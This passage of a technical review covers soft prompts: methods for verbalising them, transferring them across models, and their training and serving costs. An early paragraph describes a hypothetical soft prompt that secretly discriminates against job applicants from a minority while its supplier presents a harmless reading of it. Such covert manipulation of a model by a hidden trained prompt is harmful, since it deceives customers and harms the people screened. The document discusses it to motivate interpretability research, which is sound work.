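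Ordinary training may not leave a soft prompt near any words. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language. This is compatible with the results on GPT-2, where the extra loss term kept the prompts near real words. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a prompt trained without such a term to make a model answer concisely. Its nearest tokens were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, with cosine similarities of only about 0.09.

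Bailey and colleagues argue that soft prompts could make deployed models vulnerable to malicious manipulation, because nobody can currently interpret them. Khashabi and colleagues describe a hypothetical supplier that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless reading of it. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but the customers don't notice because their test cases include no one from that group. Customers could run into the same problem with a fine-tuned model, but here the harmless reading also gives them a false sense of security.

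### Asking the model

The frozen model must extract information from a soft prompt to act on it, so it might also be able to describe that information. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called InSPEcT, which runs the model twice to produce a verbalisation, or natural-language description.

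In the first run, the model processes the soft prompt, and the software saves the internal vectors at one layer. In the second run, the model processes an ordinary text that lists a few other tasks with their labels, such as identifying an emotion as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The list ends with one placeholder token for each vector of the soft prompt. At a chosen layer, the software overwrites the placeholders' internal vectors with the saved ones, and the model continues the text. If the saved vectors carry information about the soft prompt's task, the model should describe that task in the same format as the others.

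Ramati and colleagues trained prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors for Llama models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The best descriptions named every class label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ROUGE-1 against reference descriptions. One description of a film review prompt was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally became more accurate as the prompt's accuracy on its task rose, and longer prompts gave better descriptions. Some outputs were fragments or nonsense, especially early in training. Relevant labels still appeared when the researchers left the example tasks out of the second run, so the descriptions' content did not come from those examples.

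The descriptions also helped to find faults. Prompts for SST-5 reached only 50 to 60% accuracy, and their descriptions often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral" out of the five ratings. The model did confuse the missing ratings with their neighbours, labelling about half of the "terrible" reviews as "bad".

Another test used the SNLI dataset, which has the same kind of task as MNLI and contains words misleadingly associated with one answer. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on it and asked the model which features the prompts used. They then checked whether the model overused the answer associated with a word. For example, if the second sentence follows from the first in 65% of the examples containing "outside", and the model gives that answer for 70%, its bias is five percentage points. The bias was generally positive when a description mentioned such words, and centred on zero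 when it didn't. Such a description is more informative than a correct task name because it identifies a flaw that the task's instructions don't mention.

InSPEcT's results depend heavily on which layer the software saves the vectors from and which layer it inserts them into. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most of the 1,024 layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B produced nonsense. They chose the best pair by comparing the outputs with known task descriptions, which took about 25 minutes per task. Someone who has found an unknown soft prompt has no such description, and would have to choose the layers using other prompts whose tasks are known.

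### Soft prompts inside a sentence

A more direct approach, called self-verbalisation, is to put the trained vectors into a question and ask the model what they mean. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with single new words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to a model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, on examples of a concept such as flattery or incorrect answers. The model could then describe the word, explaining the one for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

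Ordinary soft prompts give poorer results. The experiments in *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* distilled known instructions into prompts of four vectors for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The prompt for "Be concise." closed 97% of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. When asked what the prompt meant, the model mentioned conciseness in one answer, but other answers were as vague as "Rewrite." When asked about a prompt that made it respond in Spanish, the model replied in Spanish but did not identify the instruction. A soft prompt affects every answer the model gives while the prompt is in place, including answers about the prompt itself.

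To avoid this, the method trains the vectors inside short sentence frames such as "Be ___", "Please ___" and "You should ___", and varies the frame from step to step. Trained this way, the concise prompt closed 99% of the gap, and every description the model gave was correct, including the exact words "Be concise." The model described the Spanish prompt as "Please respond in Spanish." A companion summary, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), reports that the method also worked for a prompt that makes the model give wrong answers.

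A partial explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features in a middle layer. The ordinary soft prompt activated only five of these, mostly ones that respond to noise and anomalies. The prompt trained in frames activated 36 of the 532, or 7%, including features for summaries, brevity and short answers. It therefore produced nearly the same behaviour as the instruction with a quite different internal pattern.

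In the last test, the target behaviour didn't come from a written instruction. The researchers added a vector to the model's internal activations that pushed it towards dramatic literary prose, then trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The model described the framed prompt as an instruction to "Emulate J.G. Ballard", but also to speak for a character called Iaeb Jagthos, whom it seems to have invented. The framed prompt closed 66% of the gap and the ordinary one 76%, so the frame made the imitation worse here. The clear successes all involved one small model and instructions that fit in one short sentence. They don't show whether a model could list twenty rules that a customer service prompt had learned from examples.

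### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator on pairs of soft prompts and texts. Nobody knows the true description of a soft prompt, so each text described the task its soft prompt was trained on. Each soft prompt needs its own dataset, so they had to build thousands of datasets.

For the first translator, the researchers generated 5,500 classification datasets. Each had 100 sentences for each of five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software. They trained a 20-vector soft prompt for Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset. The translator was a copy of the same model, adapted with a rank-4 LoRA. It took the 20 vectors as input and learned to write out the five labels. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs of soft prompts and labels for testing.

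On these test prompts, the translator recovered 80% of the correct labels on average. InSPEcT recovered none, even after a search for the best pair of layers on a sample of the training data. The gap was smaller on the five public tasks that Khashabi and colleagues used. The translator recovered every label for four tasks and 83% for TREC. InSPEcT recovered every label for three, 60% for SST-5 and 16% for TREC.

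The 80% figure does not penalise extra labels, so guessing can raise it. F1, which does penalise them, was 0.68. For a prompt trained on drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, the translator output all five but added harp, cello and banjo. A translator that had detected only the theme of musical instruments could have got some of the five right by guessing.

The researchers trained the second translator on 539 varied language tasks, each with a written instruction and ten paraphrases of it. They tested it on 96 other tasks by using its descriptions as text prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. For each soft prompt, they sampled ten descriptions, kept the one that did best on the task's training examples, and scored it on the test examples. These descriptions scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L, about 32% of the soft prompts' average score. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%.

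The 32% is a weaker measure of the translation than it seems, because the tasks' own written instructions also kept only about a third of the soft prompts' performance. Choosing the best of ten descriptions also raised the translator's score from about 0.18, but this selection requires labelled examples of the task, which someone examining an unknown prompt may not have.

The translator's errors are fluent, which makes them harder to notice than InSPEcT's, which often look like nonsense. It translated a prompt for SST-5, a task of rating film reviews, as a prompt for sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. For a task about cause and effect, its output included the correct labels, "plausible" and "not plausible", but wrongly described the task as judging explanations for plot holes.

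Kongsomjit and colleagues say that their translator can describe a soft prompt's task but not how the prompt gets the model to do it, because the translator's training texts never covered that. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't reveal a hidden rule or a bias. Its descriptions could also be accurate when the prompt worked badly. With one prompt, the model chose the right label out of pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow only 41% of the time, yet the translator's description included all five. The researchers suggest that the prompt may contain the right instruction but the model fails to carry it out. Either way, the description matches the task the prompt was trained for, which may differ from what the prompt makes the model do.

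### Plausible, useful and faithful descriptions

Patel and colleagues say that an interpretable prompt must be scrutable, meaning that a person can understand the text, and faithful, meaning that the text captures what the soft prompt does. They propose three measures of faithfulness: the distance between the soft prompt's vectors and the embeddings of the text, the difference between the model's outputs with each, and the difference in task performance. The distance is unreliable on its own, because the prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained were very close to texts unrelated to what the prompts did.

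They then tried to train readable prompts directly. They measured readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity}(w_1, \dots, w_p) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big)$$

The main experiments used reinforcement learning to search for text prompts for a small version of GPT-2. On film reviews, five-token prompts reached 81% accuracy when the reward depended only on accuracy, and 71% when it also gave perplexity a small weight. When the reward depended only on perplexity, accuracy inevitably fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

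Patel and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance, but their evidence is weak. The prompts were made of ordinary tokens, the models were tiny, and the prompt rated more readable was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". The researchers acknowledge that perplexity favored common words without producing a meaningful instruction. The prompts trained in sentence frames suggest that the trade-off isn't universal, since framing made the concise prompt easier to describe and slightly more effective.

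Most tests of a verbalisation compare its wording with the known task. A good match shows that the vectors carry information about the task and that the method can extract it, but not that the description is complete. Describing the job-applicant prompt as "rank these candidates by qualifications" would get full marks for wording but leave out the discrimination.

Using the description as a prompt is a harder test, but it measures whether the description works as an instruction, not just whether it contains the right information. One InSPEcT description of an AGNews soft prompt listed all four topics and one extra. Used as a text prompt, it gave 8.4% accuracy, compared with 95% for the soft prompt. Random guessing among the four topics would give 25%, so the model was probably not answering with a label at all. Ramati and colleagues say they never meant their descriptions to replace soft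 prompts.

A model's description of a new word can work as a prompt while telling a human reader little or nothing. Hewitt and colleagues inserted such descriptions into the model's context and measured whether the word's concept appeared in the output. In some cases they found "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model in a similar way.

To show that a description reflects the cause of a behaviour, researchers would have to change what the description mentions and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Ramati and colleagues propose editing a description, converting it back into a soft prompt and measuring the effect, but they did not run this experiment. Their SNLI test comes closest, because the words in a description predicted a specific error in the model's answers. That result is still a correlation, and the test relied on a published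 list of misleading words, so spotting such errors would be harder for a reviewer who doesn't know which biases to expect.

### Whether opacity explains low adoption

Several of these studies give opacity as a reason people avoid soft prompts. Ramati and colleagues call soft prompts "widely-adopted" and, in the same sentence, less favoured than alternatives because they are opaque. They support the second claim with research papers on prompting, which are not evidence of how developers choose.

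A more basic problem with this explanation is that LoRA is opaque too. Neither its trained matrices nor the weight changes from full fine-tuning have rows that anyone could look up in a vocabulary. Developers still use both methods widely and judge the results mainly by how the adapted model behaves, so unreadable parameters are not enough to explain why soft prompts are rare.

Soft prompts may be easier to interpret than weight changes because they enter the model the same way words do. The success of sentence frames fits this idea. But researchers have also had models describe the differences between two sets of weights, and none of these studies compares how well the two approaches work. Kongsomjit and colleagues mention translating LoRA weights into text only as possible future work.

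The opacity of soft prompts is a better reason to prefer system prompts. Someone reading a system prompt can see what the developer asked for, although the model may not comply, as the failures to refuse off-topic requests showed. Developers have to test the model's behaviour with either kind of prompt, but they can compare that behaviour with a system prompt line by line.

Opacity could still contribute to low adoption in combination with performance. Developers who need readable instructions will write a system prompt, and those who don't can choose LoRA, which did better than soft prompts in the GPT-3 experiments, though not in every later comparison. Opacity would then explain only why the first group doesn't use soft prompts.

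## Moving a soft prompt to another model

A developer who switches language models can keep the system prompt, because the new model will tokenise the text and look up its own embeddings. A soft prompt skips that step because it consists of vectors trained as input for one particular model. Another model may be unable to load them, or may respond in a way unrelated to the task they were trained for.

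### Why the vectors do not carry over

The most obvious obstacle is vector length. Each vector in a soft prompt has 768 numbers for BERT-base but 4,096 for T5-XXL, and a model cannot process vectors of the wrong length. The two models' vocabularies also differ, so only some tokens in one have a counterpart in the other.

Even when both match, the two models may use different coordinates. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. In model A, "good" is at (1, 0), "film" is at (0, 1), and a trained soft prompt vector is at (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with "good" and 0.6 with "film". Model B has the same embeddings turned by 90 degrees, so "good" is at (0, 1) and "film" is at (−1, 0). In model B, the copied vector (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.6 with "good" and −0.8 with "film". To keep the original similarities, the vector would have to be (−0.6, 0.8).

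The two models can still treat all ordinary text identically. If $E$ is model A's embedding table, $W$ a weight matrix that multiplies the embeddings, and $R$ the rotation, model B can compensate with the matrix $R^\top W$:

$$(ER)(R^\top W) = EW$$

Training scores a model only on its predictions on text, so different random starting weights can lead to different embedding coordinates. Suppose model B is model A with its coordinates rotated by $R$, so that token embeddings $E$ become $ER$ and the weights $W$ that multiply them become $R^\top W$. Both models then compute $EW$ for ordinary text, because $RR^\top = I$. A soft prompt $P$ copied from A to B is not rotated, so B computes $PR^\top W$ instead of $PW$.

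Coordinates can also shift when a provider trains an existing model further. IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle*, a documentation page for its hosting service, says that IBM periodically modifies its own models in place, and that applications pick up any resulting change in output. Such a modification could make a soft prompt less accurate even if the developer has changed nothing.

Related models may be similar enough that a soft prompt trained on one also helps the other. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts of one to three vectors that help the model Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialised images. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they raised its average score by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. On the original model, they had beaten text prompts by 1.7 to 3.4 points. Results varied by 20 to 28% between training runs, so the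 0.8-point gain is weak evidence that the prompts work on the newer model.

### Converting the vectors with word embeddings

The converters that need the least computation compare the two models' embedding tables, and require neither labelled examples nor further training on the new model. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) tested three. The first finds the matrix that best maps the old embeddings of 4,000 tokens to their new embeddings, then applies it to the soft prompt. In the two-dimensional example, the two words are enough to recover the rotation exactly. The second uses a small neural network instead of the matrix. The third writes each prompt vector as a weighted sum of old token embeddings, then applies the same weights to the new ones.

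The study tested 100-vector prompts moved between three copies of T5-Base trained from different random seeds, and between the Base and Large sizes. The tasks, SST-2 and IMDB, both involve judging film reviews. On SST-2, T5-Base scored 59.2% without a prompt, 64.7% with a converted prompt and 92.3% with a newly trained one. The corresponding scores on IMDB were 65.6%, 67.1% and 94.2%. Having the same width and vocabulary was therefore not enough to preserve most of the benefit.

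Even these scores came from an easier test, in which the software compared the probabilities of the permitted labels. When the model had to write its own answer, the converted prompts scored zero because it usually wrote something other than a label. The paper's headline success rate is for IMDB prompts moved from Base to Large, where 88.9% of the converted prompts did better than no prompt. Only 51.8% of these converted prompts beat the average random prompt. Conversion also worked less well for prompts that had been trained longer, which Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the original model.

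Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, use relative coordinates, which describe a vector by its similarity to known words. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies. These serve as anchors, with embeddings $a_1, \dots, a_k$ in the old model and $a'_1, \dots, a'_k$ in the new one.
2. For each soft prompt vector $v$, list its cosine similarities to the anchors in the old model: $r(v) = (\cos(v, a_1), \dots, \cos(v, a_k))$. Keep the 8,192 highest values and set the others to zero.
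3. Start with a random vector $v'$ of the new model's width and compute its list $r'(v')$ from the new embeddings.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust $v'$ until the two lists are as similar as possible, again measured by cosine.
5. Rescale the resulting vectors so that their numbers have the same mean and standard deviation as the new model's word embeddings, because cosine similarity ignores length.

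In the two-dimensional example, the list is (0.8, 0.6), and the search in model B finds (−0.6, 0.8). The gradients in step 4 involve only the embedding table, so the search takes little compute even for a large model.

Wu and colleagues tested five-vector prompts on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. When they copied the vectors unchanged between models of equal width, accuracy was between 0.1% and 6.3%. The table shows the results for prompts trained on RoBERTa-base, the best single source model.

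| New model | Written prompt | Converted soft prompt | Soft prompt trained on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 31.3% | 50.6% |
| BERT-large | 32.2% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.6% | 25.1% | 41.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 18.6% | 26.1% | 43.0% |
| ALBERT-large | 24.4% | 24.7% | 43.8% |

The converted prompts kept 53 to 62% of the accuracy of newly trained ones and beat the written prompt on four of the five models. Prompts from BERT-base beat the written prompt on only one. Prompts from RoBERTa-large never exceeded 12.5% on another model, possibly because a larger model has many equally good prompts for a task, each tied to details of that model. Prompts trained on GPT-2, the only left-to-right family in the study, also often did worse than written ones. Most current models are left-to-right, so their prompts may transfer poorly too.

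### Training a converter on the new model

Other methods use the new model's predictions to train the conversion. Su, Wang and colleagues first moved soft prompts between 17 tasks on the same model in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021). The prompts generally transferred well between tasks of the same type, such as from one kind of review to another, but on other types they often did no better than random vectors.

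They then moved prompts from RoBERTa-large, with about 330 million parameters, to the much larger T5-XXL. A two-layer network, called a projector, converted all of a prompt's vectors together into new ones. When they trained the projector to imitate a prompt made for T5-XXL, it reproduced that prompt, but the prompts it produced for every other task gave roughly chance results. One reason may be that a task has no single correct prompt. Two T5-XXL prompts trained for the same task from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29.

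Training the projector to reduce the task loss on T5-XXL worked better, though it required labelled examples and gradients through the large model. A projector trained on laptop reviews gave 89.3% on SST-2 and 85.7% on restaurant reviews, compared with 97.4% and 88.1% for prompts trained directly. On MNLI, which involves comparing two sentences, it gave 32.4%, about the same as guessing. A projector trained on MNLI gave 88.2% on SNLI, a similar task, but 48.8% on SST-2.

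A converted prompt can also be a starting point for further training. With the MNLI projector, training on the three sentence-comparison tasks reached the same result as ordinary prompt tuning 18 to 30 times faster. Training on some other tasks was no faster.

A trained converter makes most sense when it can serve many prompts. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) moved the prompts of a recommendation system that had one trained vector per user. Retraining the prompts of about 30,000 Amazon customers for a larger Llama model took 24 hours. Training one shared converter on 2,000 of the customers took 29 minutes and gave slightly more accurate rating predictions. Training the converter still required the 2,000 customers' rating histories and gradients through the new model.

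On all three datasets, a converter trained on every user beat fully retraining the prompts, but the retrained prompts were a weak baseline. For news recommendations, they ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhao, Gao and colleagues suggest that a shared converter learns a more general mapping than thousands of separately trained vectors. A company with one well-trained prompt for each of ten tasks would gain much less from a converter.

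Labelled data can also be a problem if they are private and the model runs on a provider's servers. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called POST that keeps the data with the user. The provider first trains a small model to imitate the large one and gives it to the user. The user trains a soft prompt on the small model and sends back only the vectors. The provider then trains a new prompt for the large model on public text, so that the large model's predictions resemble the small model's and the new prompt changes them in the same way as the old prompt changed the small model's.

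The table gives accuracy on Llama-2-7B. The small model has two layers instead of 32. In the last two tasks, the model must extract a film's director or genre from a description.

| Task | No prompt | Small model's prompt, copied | POST | Prompt trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.7% | 55.3% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 44.5% | 41.7% | 61.2% | 72.0% |
| Arise TV (news topics) | 76.6% | 54.2% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
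| MPQA (opinions) | 53.1% | 33.0% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Film director | 70.8% | 43.6% | 75.7% | 92.3% |
| Film genre | 51.3% | 50.5% | 61.4% | 89.4% |

On every task, copying the vectors was worse than using no prompt. POST recovered 60 to 87% of the gain from direct training on the four classification tasks, but only about a quarter on the two extraction tasks. The classification figures use the better of two public datasets. With the other dataset, the MPQA score fell to 76.2%, below the 83.8% that the small model reached by itself. POST also requires the provider to create the small model and run the final training.

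### What text prompts lose

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested text prompts that a program had optimised on the same two-layer model. They pasted these prompts directly into Llama-2-7B. The text prompts beat soft prompts converted by Wu and colleagues' method on five of seven tasks, scoring 81.3% against 62.4% on SST-2. POST beat the text prompts on six of the seven. A soft prompt can therefore perform better than a text prompt after a move to another model, but only with extra training that the text prompt doesn't need.

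A text prompt can still work less well when pasted into another model. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for different models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.7% with the best prompt for GPT-5 and 79.5% with its own. The loss was much smaller in the other direction, where GPT-5 scored 97.0% with Llama's prompt and 99.4% with its own. In their method, a language model describes how good prompts for the two models differ, then rewrites the old prompt accordingly. On a set of competition problems, o3 scored 48.6% with the prompt from GPT-4o and 56.4% with the rewritten version. GPT-4o had scored only 5.5% on these problems, so moving the old prompt unchanged to the stronger model had already brought a large improvement.

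In other measurements too, how well a prompt transfers depends on the models and on how closely the prompt was fitted to the first one. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts optimised for each of 11 models lowered accuracy on the other models by an average of 1.4% compared with those models' ordinary prompts, so the benefit of optimisation was lost. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually still helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, though less than they helped DeepSeek-V3, and occasionally made results worse. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions optimised for Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the score of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a bracket-matching task from 72.5% to 80%.

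Text prompts cut down to the minimum for one model can fail completely on other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B that worked on none of the five other models tested. For ordinary prompts, *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably, while output formats and provider-specific conventions need adjusting. A developer can find and rewrite those passages by hand, which isn't possible with a soft prompt.

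### How often a developer would have to retrain

Providers replace hosted models often enough for this to matter. IBM lists when models became available on its shared hardware and when it withdrew them:

| Model | Available | Withdrawn | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 7 December 2023 | 15 October 2025 | 22 |
| Mistral Large (most regions) | 21 June 2024 | 8 October 2025 | 16 |
| Llama 3 405B | 23 July 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 20 |
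| Granite 3 8B | 21 October 2024 | 22 February 2026 | 16 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 20 February 2025 | 22 February 2026 | 12 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 16 April 2025 | 22 February 2026 | 10 |

The language models on IBM's list, including those that also accept images, had a median lifetime of about 13 months. At that rate, a developer would have to retrain each soft prompt two or three times in three years, and a company with 50 soft prompts would train roughly 50 replacements a year. These figures may be too high, because the list leaves out models that are still in service. But a developer who adopts a model six months after its release has less time before the first replacement. A developer who upgraded to each new version of Granite 3 would also have had to retrain twice within six months, well before IBM withdrew any of them.

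IBM promises at least 90 days' notice before it withdraws one of its own models, and at least 30 days for other companies' models. During that time, IBM can bar customers from tuning the model while still letting them use it. If the shop in the earlier example changed its refund period after such a bar, it could edit a system prompt but could not retrain the soft prompt for the old model.

Developers who run an open model on their own hardware can keep using it when a newer one comes out, and IBM lets customers deploy some withdrawn models separately. To benefit from a better model, both groups would still have to retrain their soft prompts. If they have kept the training examples, much of the work is choosing the learning rate again and testing the result. A system prompt also needs testing on the new model.

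LoRA has the same problem. Its correction $BA$ must match the shape of the weight matrix and depends on the coordinates that matrix uses. In the rotated model B, the first layer would need $R^\top BA$ instead. Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues note that parameter-efficient methods need retraining when the frozen model changes, and so does full fine-tuning. The need to retrain therefore favours system prompts, but gives developers no reason to choose LoRA over soft prompts.

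## What soft prompts cost to train and to serve

A soft prompt has four costs: training, storage, the computation it adds to each request, and the engineering work around it. The training cost recurs each time a developer retrains the prompt for a new model. The 2021 papers put most emphasis on storage, which is now the smallest of the four.

### Training

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the soft prompt $P$. The prompt enters the model below the first layer, and the loss comes out above the last. If $X_\ell$ is the matrix of vectors after layer $\ell$, and the model has $N$ layers, the chain rule gives

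$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial X_N}\,\frac{\partial X_N}{\partial X_{N-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial X_2}{\partial X_1}\,\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial P}.$$

Training a soft prompt requires a backward pass through the whole model, even if the prompt has only a few thousand values. The chain rule gives the prompt's gradient as a product of factors, each of which depends on the frozen weights of one layer, and none of them can be left out.

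Training a soft prompt takes less memory than full fine-tuning, mainly because the optimiser has less to store. Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every trained value, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), each byte of trained parameters therefore needs one more byte for the gradient and two for the averages. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, and full fine-tuning adds another 48 GB. A soft prompt of 100 vectors takes up 0.8 MB and training it adds 2.4 MB, though the model's 16 GB of frozen weights must still be in memory.

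Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Their size depends on the number of layers, the batch size and the length of the text, but hardly at all on the number of trained values. Freezing the weights lets the software discard some activations, but the backward pass still needs those from attention and the other nonlinear steps. Training can take much less memory if the backward pass never enters the frozen model. Ladder-side tuning, which Lialin and colleagues also describe, achieves this by training a small network beside the model. On T5-Base, it needed a third of the memory of full fine-tuning and half that of LoRA. LoRA must therefore have needed about two thirds as much as full fine-tuning, although it trains far fewer values.

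The saving in arithmetic is also limited. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications of about the same size: one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of the matrix's input and one for the gradient of the matrix itself. Freezing the matrix removes only the last, so a training step takes about two thirds as much computation. LoRA gets almost the same saving. Soft prompts also tend to learn slowly, and the extra training steps can cancel the saving.

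### A 2,000-token system prompt and 100 trained vectors

Suppose a developer can steer an 8-billion-parameter model with either a 2,000-token system prompt or 100 trained vectors. The model has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has eight heads that store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. Each number takes two bytes.

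The soft prompt's file is $100 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 819{,}200$ bytes, or about 0.8 MB. The system prompt is about 8 KB of text, and a rank-8 LoRA on the four attention matrices of every layer is about 13.6 MB. A hundred versions of any of these would fit on a phone, so file size is no longer a reason to choose one over another.

The key-value cache is much larger than the files. For each token, it takes up

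$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB},$$

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. The same formula gives 141 MiB per 1,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and this is also the figure that Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, report.

Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 16 billion in total. Each new token also attends to the prefix, which takes about $4 \times 4{,}096 \times 32$ operations per prefix position.

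| | System prompt | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 2,000 | 100 |
| File | 8 KB | 0.8 MB |
| Key-value cache | 250 MiB | 12.5 MiB |
| Operations to process the prefix | 32 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Operations per later token to attend to the prefix | 1.05 billion | 0.05 billion |

The soft prompt needs a twentieth of the memory and computation that the system prompt does. If 40 users send requests at once and the server keeps a separate copy of the prompt for each, the system prompt takes up 9.8 GiB of the graphics processor's memory and the soft prompt takes up 0.5 GiB. These savings would give a busy service a good reason to train a soft prompt.

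### Prefix caching

Those figures assume that the server processes the system prompt again for every request, which it doesn't have to do. A token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so two requests that begin with the same 2,000 tokens have identical caches for those tokens. With prefix caching, the server keeps the first request's cache, reuses the matching part for the second, and starts computing at the first token that differs. It can also keep one copy in memory for all current requests that share the prompt.

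Prefix caching works only if the opening of a prompt exactly matches that of an earlier prompt. Fixed instructions should therefore come before details that vary, such as the user's name or the time of day, because a change in the first line prevents the server from reusing the cache. The server also deletes a cache that nobody has used for a while.

Once the server has cached both prefixes, it doesn't need to process either again. The system prompt then takes up only 237.5 MiB more memory in total than the soft prompt, or 0.3% of the memory on an 80 GB processor. Each new token attends to 2,000 positions with the system prompt and 100 with the soft prompt, so the soft prompt saves about one billion of 17 billion operations per token, or 6%. This share is probably smaller in larger models, because the weights grow much faster than the cache. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger,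 Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cache of Qwen3-235B is only about 30% larger than that of Qwen3-4B. The system prompt also takes up 2,000 positions in the model's context window, which is nearly all of GPT-3's window but less than 2% of Llama 3.1's.

Providers pass much of the saving from caching on to customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, so a cached token costs 2.5% of the regular input price. In 2025, Anthropic charged 10%. OpenAI's *Flagship models* puts cached input for the GPT-6.2 models at 5% of the regular input price, while an earlier OpenAI table put it at 10% for GPT-6 Astra.

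A request to Fable 5.2 with a 2,000-token system prompt, a 200-token question and a 300-token answer costs 2.96 cents without caching, of which 1.6 cents are for the system prompt. Caching the system prompt cuts the cost by 53%, to 1.40 cents. If Anthropic accepted 100 trained vectors in place of the system prompt and charged for them as cached tokens, the request would cost 1.36 cents, less than 3% below the cost with caching.

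OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to cache a GPT-6.2 prefix for 30 minutes and 2.5 times to cache it for 12 hours. The 30-minute option saves money from the second request and the 12-hour option from the third. With the 12-hour option, a service that gets one request an hour would pay 3.05 times the price of one uncached prefix for 12 requests, instead of 12 times.

### When a training run pays for itself

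A soft prompt that replaces 2,000 tokens with 100 vectors saves the price of 1,900 input tokens on each request. The number of requests needed to recover the training cost $C$ is

$$N = \frac{C}{1{,}900 \times \text{price per token}}.$$

Suppose the computing time for training, including a search for a good learning rate, costs $100, and the time an engineer spends preparing examples and testing the result brings the total to $5,000. Token prices can stand in for the cost of serving, though they include the provider's profit. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's earlier table, is the closest match to a small model. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.01 per million cached input tokens.

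| Price used | Saving per request | Requests to recover $100 | Requests to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, not cached | $0.00019 | 530,000 | 26 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, cached | $0.000019 | 5.3 million | 263 million |
| Fable 5.2, not cached | $0.0152 | 6,600 | 330,000 |
| Fable 5.2, cached | $0.00038 | 263,000 | 13 million |

At GPT-6 Luna's cached price, a service with 10,000 requests a day would need about 17 months to recover even the $100. The models on IBM's list were available for a median of 13 months, so the developer would probably have to train a new prompt before recovering the cost of the old one. A service with a million requests a day would recover the $100 in less than a week, but would need almost nine months to recover the $5,000. The Fable rows are too favourable, because training a prompt for such a large model would cost far more than $100.

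Services with little traffic benefit least from caching because their cache expires between requests, but they also have few requests over which to spread the training cost. At one request an hour, replacing an uncached text prompt with a soft prompt on Fable 5.2 would save $133 a year.

The calculation does not include differences in answer quality. A soft prompt that made an important task noticeably more accurate could be worth $5,000 even if it saved no tokens. But a developer willing to train something for higher accuracy could also train a LoRA, so the costs of those two methods need comparing as well.

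### Serving LoRA

The LoRA correction $BA$ adds no computation to a request once a developer has merged it into the original weights $W_0$, whereas even a short soft prompt gives the model extra positions to attend to in every request.

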